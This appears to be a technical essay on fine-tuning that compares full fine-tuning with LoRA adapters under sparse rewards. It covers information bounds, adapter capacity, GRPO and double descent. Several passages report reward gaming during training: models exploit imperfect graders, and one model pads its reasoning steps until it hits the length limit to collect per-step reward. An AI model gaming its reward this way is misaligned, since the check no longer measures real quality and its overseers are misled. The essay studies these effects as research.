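# Overfitting Under Sparse Supervision: Full Fine-Tuning and Restricted Adapter Updates

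## Full fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and sparse supervision

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained on a large body of general data. A developer can update all of the model's parameters, which is called full fine-tuning, or freeze them and train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The feedback used in training is often sparse, such as a few hundred labelled examples or a single right-or-wrong mark for an answer thousands of words long. A common argument holds that full fine-tuning will overfit under such sparse supervision, meaning that the model will learn peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere, and that an adapter helps prevent this by restricting how the model can change. The argument rests partly on comparing the number of bits in the feedback with the number of trainable parameters, and partly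 on an assumption about how training uses parameters beyond those needed to fit the examples.

### Weights and full fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. These probabilities are determined by the model's weights, which are numbers stored mostly in large matrices that multiply vectors as they pass through the network. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an optimiser uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true tokens more probable. The learning rate controls the size of the step.

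Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on human judgements of quality, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR applies to tasks where an automatic check can verify the answer, as in mathematics.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe this as moving from the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has one entry for every weight. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that is 175 billion entries for each new task. Full fine-tuning therefore has as many degrees of freedom, or independent ways to change the model, as the model has weights.

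### Low-rank adaptation

Storage was the problem that Hu and colleagues set out to solve, since a separate 175-billion-parameter copy for every task is expensive to keep and to run. Their answer was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each pretrained matrix W frozen and adds to it a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The setting r is the rank, the largest number of independent directions that the product BA can have. A reduces an input vector to r numbers, and B expands those numbers into an output. The added term can therefore depend on at most r independent features of its input, however long training lasts.

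Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Only B changes at the first step, because changing A has no effect while B is zero. The constant α scales the added term; Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* used α = 32 in its experiments. Dividing by r keeps the expected size of the first update the same at every rank, so the developer doesn't have to search for a new learning rate each time r changes. After training, the developer can add this term to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

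The saving is easy to calculate for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical size in a model with several billion parameters.

| What may change | Calculation | Trainable parameters | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| LoRA at rank 1 | 1 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 8,192 | 0.05% |

Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 LoRA applied to every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model. Some adapters are even smaller, such as TinyLoRA from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Raising the LoRA rank r loosens the restriction on the update, and Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA on every weight matrix roughly recovers the expressive power of full fine-tuning once r reaches the rank of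 the pretrained matrices.

### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Nothing in LoRA depends on the kind of feedback. In supervised fine-tuning the feedback is a written answer y to a question x, and training lowers the loss

−log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Each token is a target in its own right, so a thousand-token answer supplies a thousand small corrections. Supervision of this kind becomes sparse when examples are few or when the answer is only a short label, such as "positive" for a film review.

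Policy-gradient training, the form of reinforcement learning at issue here, needs no written answer. The model produces its own, a check scores it, and the update makes the whole answer more or less probable according to the score. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. The policy-gradient loss is

−A(x, y) · log p(y | x)

and it differs from the supervised loss in two respects: the model itself writes y, and a factor A, the advantage, multiplies the log-probability. The advantage expresses how much better an answer scored than other answers to the same question, and it can be negative. Supervised fine-tuning, in the common formula that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, derive for both methods, is the case in which the coefficient is always 1.

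*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard way to compute the advantage. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and compares them with each other. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, give the version for correctness rewards, in which each reward rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and use groups of eight:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

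The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero.

A model might write eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?", each with several hundred tokens of working. Two reach the correct result, 408, and six don't. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token receives its answer's advantage, so a mistake that the model corrected before reaching 408 gets +1.73, and a sound first step in a failed attempt gets −0.58.

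If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of the others −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Thinking Machines Lab used a simpler variant that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With two of the eight answers right, this gives +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Full GRPO also has a clipping rule, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability too far on one batch of answers, and an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model.

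This is a clear case of sparse supervision. The eight answers may contain several thousand tokens, but the only information about correctness is eight right-or-wrong marks, which Morris and colleagues count as at most eight bits.

### What people mean by overfitting

Researchers use the word for at least three different failures, and a method that prevents one of them need not prevent the others.

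Overfitting in the textbook sense is a generalisation gap, which is performance on the training examples minus performance on new examples of the same kind. Measuring it requires scoring the same model in the same way on both sets. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for twenty passes over a set of competition problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. Both scores improved for the first five passes. After that, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. The extra training opened a gap of about five points, which the held-out score alone would not have shown. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also notes that satisfactory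 test results do not rule out overfitting to the training data.

The measured effect of further training also depends on the score used. On two other mathematics benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

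In reward over-optimisation, by contrast, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, because the model has learned to exploit an imperfect check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formally defines this as a rise in the share of answers the check accepts, between an earlier and a later point in training, together with a fall in the share that are correct. Wrong answers that the check accepts are not enough to meet this definition. They were present from the start in all three of the paper's settings, and in one of them correctness rose throughout.

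Detecting over-optimisation requires a second, better judge that is not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every twenty steps, this judge and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. An ordinary held-out test using only the training judge would therefore have shown steady progress. The stronger judge may be too harsh, but as Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias would shift its curve up or down and could not make it fall while the other rose.

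The third sense, off-task drift, concerns behaviour outside the trained task, and includes forgetting. A model may do equally well on old and new mathematics problems, under a perfect check, and still have become worse at following instructions. Researchers measure this drift by comparing performance on unrelated tasks before and after training. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tracked its scores on six general benchmarks, including MMLU (broad knowledge) and HumanEval (programming). They also found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ, predicted the amount of forgetting even when computed on the new task alone, so it can serve as a warning sign without an outside benchmark.

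In a training collapse, training reward and held-out performance fall together, so the model is failing to fit the training set rather than fitting it too closely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one case to small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that computed the updates, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same tokens under the same weights. After step 280, the training reward dropped from 0.574 to 0.255 and the validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. A run in which the two programs agreed exactly reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The distinction between collapse and overfitting is particularly important for adapters because restricted updates can collapse too. Kazakov and Javat report such a failure in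 LoRA at high rank and describe it as a boundary of stable optimisation. The training reward is the first thing to check, since a low test score alongside a falling training reward is not evidence of overfitting.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for adapters runs as follows.

1. Sparse supervision supplies few bits. A signal of b bits can tell apart at most 2ᵇ alternatives, however long the text it judges.
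2. Full fine-tuning has far more degrees of freedom than those bits can fix. Many different settings of the weights therefore fit the feedback equally well.
3. Training fills the undetermined directions with accidents of the training set, such as the wording of particular questions or the luck of which answers the model happened to sample.
4. A low-rank restriction removes most of those directions and keeps a good solution within reach.

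Therefore, adapters overfit less than full fine-tuning when supervision is sparse.

Several papers reason in a similar way. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in their survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, write that LoRA usually performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning but can beat it "when the latter overfits the dataset". *AdapterTune* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports that its low-rank adapters beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 settings, in one case by 91.21% to 80.65%. It attributes that margin to "implicit regularization", meaning that having few trainable parameters in itself limits how closely the model can fit the data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) presents a stronger intuition behind LoRA, that because fine-tuning data are limited, the change the model needs must lie in a low-dimensional subspace. This is a claim about the change itself, whereas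 a shortage of data limits what training can learn about that change. Hu and colleagues had hypothesized that the needed change has a low "intrinsic rank", and the second half of premise 4 depends on a similar assumption.

Premises 1 and 2 alone do not imply overfitting. A hundred linear equations in a thousand unknowns leave at least nine hundred directions in which a solution can move without breaking any of them, but nothing forces it to move. A weight that the feedback leaves undetermined could stay at its pretrained value. Premise 3 rules this out, and without it the extra freedom of full fine-tuning would be harmless. Both halves of premise 4 are also needed, because a restriction that excluded good solutions along with bad ones would produce a model that learns too little. The conclusion is most naturally about the generalisation gap, and extending it to over-optimised rewards or off-task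 drift takes further steps.

The section "How much information a sparse signal carries" tests premise 1. "Free parameters and the directions training actually uses" covers premises 2 and 3, and "What restricting an update to low rank does and does not prevent" covers premise 4. "What generalisation bounds say about small updates" examines whether the argument can be made into a mathematical guarantee. Direct comparisons, first on small labelled datasets and then with correctness rewards, test the conclusion. "Training on one example, and training thirteen parameters" returns to premises 3 and 4 in extreme cases, and "Overfitting an imperfect reward" covers cases where the check is wrong.

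## How much information a sparse signal carries

According to Premise 1, a signal of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ alternatives. Bits measure the uncertainty that a message removes, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an outcome that was certain in advance carries none. Labelling 500 film reviews "positive" or "negative" therefore supplies at most 500 bits. Counting the bits in correctness rewards takes more care, because the model writes the text it learns from and each update is a vector with an entry for every trainable weight. Only part of the information in that vector can be about which answers are right.

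### The one-bit bound

In September 2025 John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab derived a limit on that part. They treat an episode (one question, one sampled answer, one reward) as a message about an unknown reward function R, the rule that decides which answers count as right. The mutual information I(G; R) is the number of bits by which seeing the update G reduces uncertainty about R. For a sampled answer τ, the update is

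G = S × Adv, with S = ∇ log p(τ)

S is the score vector, the direction in weight space that makes the answer more probable. Adv is the advantage, a single number that sets how far training moves along S and whether it moves forwards or backwards. The derivation has four steps.

1. The model writes τ before the check runs, so S depends only on τ and the current weights. Those weights do reflect earlier rewards, which is why the derivation holds the training history fixed. Given that history, S carries no information about R.
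2. Training calculates G from S and Adv. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation can yield more information about R than its inputs contain. Hence I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R).
3. Since S contributes nothing by itself, the right-hand side equals I(Adv; R | S), which is what the advantage reveals to someone who already knows the answer.
4. No quantity can reveal more than its own entropy, the average uncertainty about its value. Hence I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv).

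The bound I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv) doesn't include the number of weights, so it holds equally for full fine-tuning and for the smallest adapter. An advantage with B possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ B bits, so a right-or-wrong reward measured against a fixed baseline gives at most one bit per episode.

GRPO compares each answer with its group, which complicates the count slightly. In a group of eight, an advantage can take 15 different values, so its entropy can exceed one bit. The whole group still carries at most eight bits, one for each mark. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through a toy version of the problem, finds a lower limit for questions with a single correct result. If the attempts end in M different results, at most one can be correct, so the marks can form only M + 1 patterns and carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Eight attempts with eight different results therefore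 give at most 3.2 bits.

### The effect of the success rate

One bit per answer is itself a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the entropy of a right-or-wrong reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for one bit | Chance that eight answers all score alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 43% |
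| 1% | 0.08 | 12.4 | 92% |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough | 100% |

The formula is symmetric, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time gets at most 0.47 bits per answer, the same as one that succeeds 10% of the time. This limit falls as training pushes the success rate towards 100%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the formula to groups of eight answers. Four right answers correspond to 1.00 bit per answer, two to 0.81 and one to 0.54. If all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the group.

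These figures are averages, and individual answers can differ widely from them. At a success rate of 1%, a right answer carries 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, while each failure carries about 0.014 bits. Supervised training on the correct answer would supply the 6.6 bits every time. The essay *bits per sample* makes this comparison in detail and also points out that at low success rates, most batches contain no successes and the occasional success causes a sudden large update. That update follows the score vector of the answer that happened to succeed, including all the parts of its wording that had nothing to do with the success.

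### Reward budgets and storage

Thinking Machines Lab used the limit of one bit per answer to estimate how much information a whole training run can provide. Its run on MATH, a set of competition problems, had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, and so at most about 5.3 million bits.

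Supervised text carries much more information than rewards do. The total loss over a first pass through a dataset, measured in bits, is an upper bound on the dataset's description length, and for language models it is usually about one bit per token. At that rate, 320 answers of a thousand tokens each contain as many bits as the rewards in the entire MATH run could supply. The estimate covers everything needed to reproduce the text word for word, so it overstates what a model must learn to do well on new examples.

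Comparing these budgets with an adapter's capacity also requires an estimate of how much each parameter can store. The usual figure of 2 bits comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies. They drew each birth date, university and employer at random, so they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored from how accurately it recalled the facts. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times.

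An adapter on a frozen model might store less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this directly by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so that every sequence contained exactly 704 bits and could not be compressed. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A rank-1 LoRA with 1.15 million parameters on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.0 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and was still improving. The 2-bit estimate therefore seems sound for adapters on all layers and, if anything, low. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, adapters confined to the attention layers stored less than a quarter as much per parameter as adapters of similar size on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately.

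| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the MATH run | 10,000 × 32 × 1 bit | at most 320,000 |
| Rewards in the R1-Zero run | 10,400 × 32 × 16 × 1 bit | at most 5.3 million |
| 10,000 written answers of 1,000 tokens | 10 million tokens × 1 bit | about 10 million |
| Storage of a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model | 3 million × 2 bits | about 6 million |
| Storage of all the weights of that model | 8 billion × 2 bits | about 16 billion |

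A rank-1 adapter, the smallest standard LoRA, can store 6 million bits, almost nineteen times the maximum of 320,000 bits that the MATH rewards could supply. Thinking Machines Lab gives this as the reason such an adapter can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The spare capacity also means that the adapter is large enough to memorise accidental features of the training set, so its small size doesn't prevent overfitting. Capacity would start to limit memorisation of the rewards only below about 160,000 parameters.

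### Reward information and sampling noise

The bound of one bit per episode limits how much information the update carries about R, but not how much it carries about τ, the particular answer that the model wrote. The bound therefore allows an episode to change the model by more than one bit's worth.

If sampling adds half a bit of randomness at each token, a thousand-token answer contains 500 bits of randomness. Unless the advantage is zero, the update makes that exact sequence of tokens more or less probable, so the weights can absorb hundreds of bits about which tokens happened to be sampled, along with at most one bit about whether the answer was correct. *sft v rl* compares the score vector to a long, complicated lever and the reward to a tiny force applied to it. The reward carries one bit, but the score vector determines which weights move. Premise 3 is about these weight changes, so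 premise 1 being true is not evidence for or against it.

Averaging removes much of the noise. The mean of the score vector over all the answers a model might write is exactly zero, because the probabilities of those answers add up to one. Updates therefore raise the probability of a phrase unrelated to success about as often as they lower it. Morris and colleagues base their account of reinforcement learning on this. For k answers to a question, they count k × H(p) bits of useful information and treat the rest of the text as noise. Features associated with success accumulate across samples, while unrelated variation cancels. With independent samples from a fixed model, the signal grows in proportion to the number of answers and the noise in proportion to its square root, so a hundred times as many answers improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold.

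Supervised fine-tuning on a written answer repeats the same demonstration on every pass, and nothing marks which of its features matter, so the model has to treat all the tokens as equally informative. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that this is why supervised training needs larger adapters than reinforcement learning, and they test the idea in their experiments with TinyLoRA. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, similarly argues that a reward supplies few bits but that all of them concern the task. It adds that the signal may have high variance, and that a few bits are enough only when the pretrained model is already close to solving the task.

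Sampling fresh answers averages out luck in which answers the model produces, but not luck in which questions were chosen for training. A shortcut that works only on the training questions earns a reward each time the model tries it, so resampling reinforces the shortcut and can contribute to the generalisation gap. Adding more questions can correct this, but sampling more answers per question can't.

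Tan and colleagues measured how much example-specific information training leaves in an adapter. They trained the same rank-4 LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, for three passes over 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy. The researchers then compared how well each adapter compressed the correct answers to its training problems and to unseen ones, and subtracted the difference they found in control adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO stored about 57.

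GRPO stored those 57 bits because the untrained model already solved 77% of such sums. It sampled the right answer to most training problems many times, and each reward reinforced the complete answer. Tan and colleagues write that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't produce, but "does not prevent storage of answers it produces often". They also planted secret two-digit codes in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in these codes, while GRPO stored nothing measurable. For each of the most frequent codes, at most ten of the 1,536 answers GRPO sampled were correct.

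The experiment supports the view that a model stores less information about its training set when trained on rewards than when trained on demonstrations. However, it covers only short answers and a single adapter, and it measures only the storage of correct answers. It would not detect traces left by the wording of long chains of reasoning, where most of the sampling noise lies.

### Denser rewards

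The one-bit ceiling comes from giving a single right-or-wrong mark at the end. *sft v rl* extends the proof to a right-or-wrong mark on every token, which raises the ceiling to one bit per token. A graded mark can also carry more information than a binary one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference on a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph and is rewarded by how much the box overlaps the true one. Replacing that reward with a pass-or-fail mark, set at 50% or 75% overlap, made little difference when the test required only 50%. At stricter thresholds, the models trained on pass-or-fail marks fell behind the one trained on the graded reward, and sampling more answers didn't close the gap.

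*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that long reasoning tasks provide less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Graded rewards can carry more information, but according to the essay, a model won't necessarily learn more from them. A 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but a model may be unable to extract more than a few.

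If the bits in the reward determine how large an adapter must be, a denser reward should call for a higher rank. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a course report at Stanford, set out to test this prediction. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems with GRPO under three rewards:

- a single mark for the correctness of the final answer;
- a score for each reasoning step, from a separate model that judges whether the step looks promising;
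- a score for each token, based on how much more probable a larger "teacher" model finds it than the student does.

The per-token reward follows Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which proposed it to remedy the sparse feedback of ordinary reinforcement learning. Gernitis combined each reward with five LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, and ran every combination three times, for 54 runs. Each run lasted 100 steps, with four questions per step and four answers per question. The table gives average accuracy on 100 held-out problems, of which the untrained model solved 37.5%.

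| Trainable part | Reward per answer | Reward per step (peak) | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Accuracy doesn't rise consistently with rank, and rank 1 comes within two percentage points of full fine-tuning under every reward. The per-step column shows peak values because accuracy in all of those runs later fell to roughly zero. The reward for each step added up over an answer, so the model learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit without giving a result. This happened at every rank, including rank 1, and under full fine-tuning.

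Gernitis concludes that the results falsify the link between information and capacity. That conclusion follows only if at least one of the rewards supplied more bits than a rank-1 adapter can store. Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of similar size, held about 2.3 million bits. A run of 100 steps with 16 answers per step produces 1,600 answers, so the correctness reward supplied at most 1,600 bits, or 0.07% of what that adapter held.

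The total for the per-token reward depends on answer length. The untrained model's answers averaged about 790 tokens, and the limit was 1,536. At one bit per token, 1,600 answers carry 1.3 million bits at the starting length and 2.5 million at the limit. Answers grew towards the limit during training, but they would have had to average about 1,440 tokens over the whole run to fill a rank-1 adapter. The densest reward therefore probably carried less information than a rank-1 adapter can store, and could have exceeded that capacity by a few percent at most. A graded score might carry more than one bit per token. At two bits, the total would be between 2.5 and 4.9 million bits, which is too much for rank 1 but well within the roughly 9 million that rank 4 can store.

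The capacity theory predicts nearly equal scores across the table, with a possible shortfall in one cell. That shortfall would have been hard to detect, because with 100 test problems chance moves a score by about five points, and the per-token reward improved accuracy by only about that much. The runs were also short, and Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's learning curves are almost the same at every rank early in training and separate only later, as the smaller adapters reach their capacity. Gernitis's results are good evidence that rank 1 performs almost as well as higher ranks in a short run on a task the model can already partly do, but they do not test the predicted relation between reward density and rank.

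Larger runs haven't settled the question either. In Thinking Machines Lab's distillation experiment, a rank-32 LoRA was 13% behind full fine-tuning after supervised training on 400,000 examples, and 6% behind after distillation on about 77,000 questions with four answers each. Because the gap existed before distillation began, what remains of it can't be attributed to the dense reward. A more decisive test would use adapters far smaller than rank 1. An adapter with 10,000 parameters, storing 2 bits in each, could hold 20,000 bits. That would be ample for the 1,600 bits of the correctness reward, but at least sixty times too small for a per-token reward that really supplied a bit per token.

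## Free parameters and the directions training actually uses

Premise 2, that many settings of the weights fit the same feedback, is almost certainly true when a model has billions of weights and each reward carries at most one bit. It also holds for ordinary adapters, since even a rank-1 LoRA has far more parameters than 500 labelled film reviews can determine. The argument against full fine-tuning therefore depends on premise 3, that training sets the weights in the undetermined directions according to accidents of the training set. That depends on how the optimiser selects among the solutions that fit.

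### Two examples and three weights

Consider a model with three weights, whose output is the weighted sum of three input numbers. Training adds a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) to the pretrained weights. Example A has input (1, 0, 1), and its output needs to rise by 3. Example B has input (0, 1, 1), and its output is already right. To fit both, the change must satisfy

δ₁ + δ₃ = 3 and δ₂ + δ₃ = 0

Every change of the form (3 − t, −t, t) fits the data equally well. For example, t = 1 gives (2, −1, 1) and t = 10 gives (−7, −10, 10).

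Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights along each example's input, in proportion to that example's remaining error. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × 3 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.3, 0, 0.3). A's output is now 2.4 too low and B's is 0.3 too high, so the second step brings the total change to (0.54, −0.03, 0.51). Every step combines (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the third entry of the change always equals the sum of the other two. The only solution with this property is (2, −1, 1), which is also the closest to the pretrained weights. An optimiser's tendency to favour some solutions over others is called its implicit bias.

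The two examples leave the direction (1, 1, −1) undetermined. If the new input is (1, 1, −1), the trained model produces the same output as the pretrained one, because the update changes that output by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The solution with t = 10 would shift it by −27, but gradient descent from the pretrained weights never reaches that solution.

A labelling mistake can still do harm. If B's label wrongly calls for a rise of 3, training arrives at (1, 1, 2) instead. The output for a new input (0, 1, 0) then changes by +1 instead of −1, while the output for (1, 1, −1) still doesn't change. The mistake alters the weights only along the directions of the training examples, so it affects new inputs only so far as they overlap with those directions. Premise 3 is false in this model because training doesn't move the weights along the spare direction, but the model can still overfit.

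Real fine-tuning differs from this example in its optimiser and its loss. Developers mostly use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) note in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that stable Adam training is close to a regime in which only the sign of each gradient matters and every weight moves by about the learning rate. At the second step above, such an update would be proportional to (1, −1, 1), which has a component along (1, 1, −1), so Adam can move into undetermined directions. As for the loss, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that with a logistic loss the weights of a linear classifier keep growing, and their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Training then no longer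 ends at the nearest fit.

### Linearised fine-tuning

A language model is not linear in its weights, but for a small enough change it is approximately so:

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ

The gradient ∇f now takes the place of the input in the analysis above. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. As long as the approximation holds, gradient descent on 500 examples with one output each can move the weights in at most 500 independent directions, however many weights there are. An input whose gradient is perpendicular to all 500 training gradients keeps its pretrained output.

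With correctness rewards, the number of available directions grows during training. A policy-gradient step on eight answers is a weighted sum of their eight score vectors, but the next step uses new answers with new score vectors. Over the 320,000 answers in Thinking Machines Lab's MATH run, sampling noise could change the weights in a great many directions.

The linear picture requires the gradients to stay nearly constant throughout training, and often they don't, so a developer cannot assume it holds for an ordinary run. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) summarises earlier work that found kernel behaviour in prompt-based fine-tuning, where the task is written as a text to complete, but only under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that linear behaviour does not always appear,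 and produces it deliberately by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. The paper derives an upper bound on the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation under that penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning without linearising the model, measuring nearness by the KL divergence between output distributions. Suppose a pretrained model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Any policy that gives only the two correct answers earns full reward. Of these policies, the one nearest the pretrained model keeps the original three-to-one ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Under the theorem, policy-gradient training converges to this policy and so adds no new preference between the correct answers.

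The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, a right-or-wrong reward and a convex family of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the family is also in it. Transformers with a fixed number of weights do not form such a family. The theorem also concerns the true expected reward, whereas real training uses small samples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the prediction on science questions with four training objectives. The two that learned from the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the two that used outside answers, with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. One of the two that learned from the model's own answers used only correct ones, so penalising wrong answers did not cause the smaller divergence.

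### When fitting noise does harm

Even a model that reproduces every error in its training labels may predict well on new inputs. The simplest case is linear regression with n examples, p weights, and inputs whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the shortest solution that fits as closely as possible adds this much to the expected squared error on new inputs:

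σ² × p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1

σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the results are as follows.

| Weights | Added test error from noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 |

The error rises steeply where the number of weights is close to the number of examples, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*. Near the peak, the model has barely enough weights to fit the noisy labels, and fitting them can require very large weights. With more weights available, the optimiser can reach a solution with much smaller ones. Cutting this model from 100,000 weights to 102 would therefore make the damage from noise about 100,000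 times worse, although a further cut to ten weights would undo most of that increase.

The three-weight model behaves similarly. Freezing the third weight leaves (3, 0, 0) as the only change that fits both examples. This change moves the weights further from their pretrained values than (2, −1, 1), the change from training all three weights. It also changes the output for the input (1, 1, −1) by 3, whereas training all three weights does not change that output.

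An adapter with millions of parameters trained on a few hundred labels is usually far from this peak, and early stopping or a penalty on large weights can flatten it. Double descent therefore shows only that having fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less overfitting, not that adapters overfit more than full fine-tuning.

The table leaves out another source of error. When all directions are equally strong, the shortest solution recovers on average only a fraction n/p of the true signal, which is 0.1% with 100,000 weights. To fit noise harmlessly and still learn the task, the model needs its useful signal in a few strong directions and the noise spread over a great many weak ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let k be the number of strong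 ones. Up to constant factors, noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/Rₖ), where Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Rₖ is the effective number of weak directions, and it equals their actual number when they all have the same variance. Overfitting is benign if k/n, n/Rₖ and the total variance divided by nλ₁ all shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows. The last condition keeps the signal from being lost.

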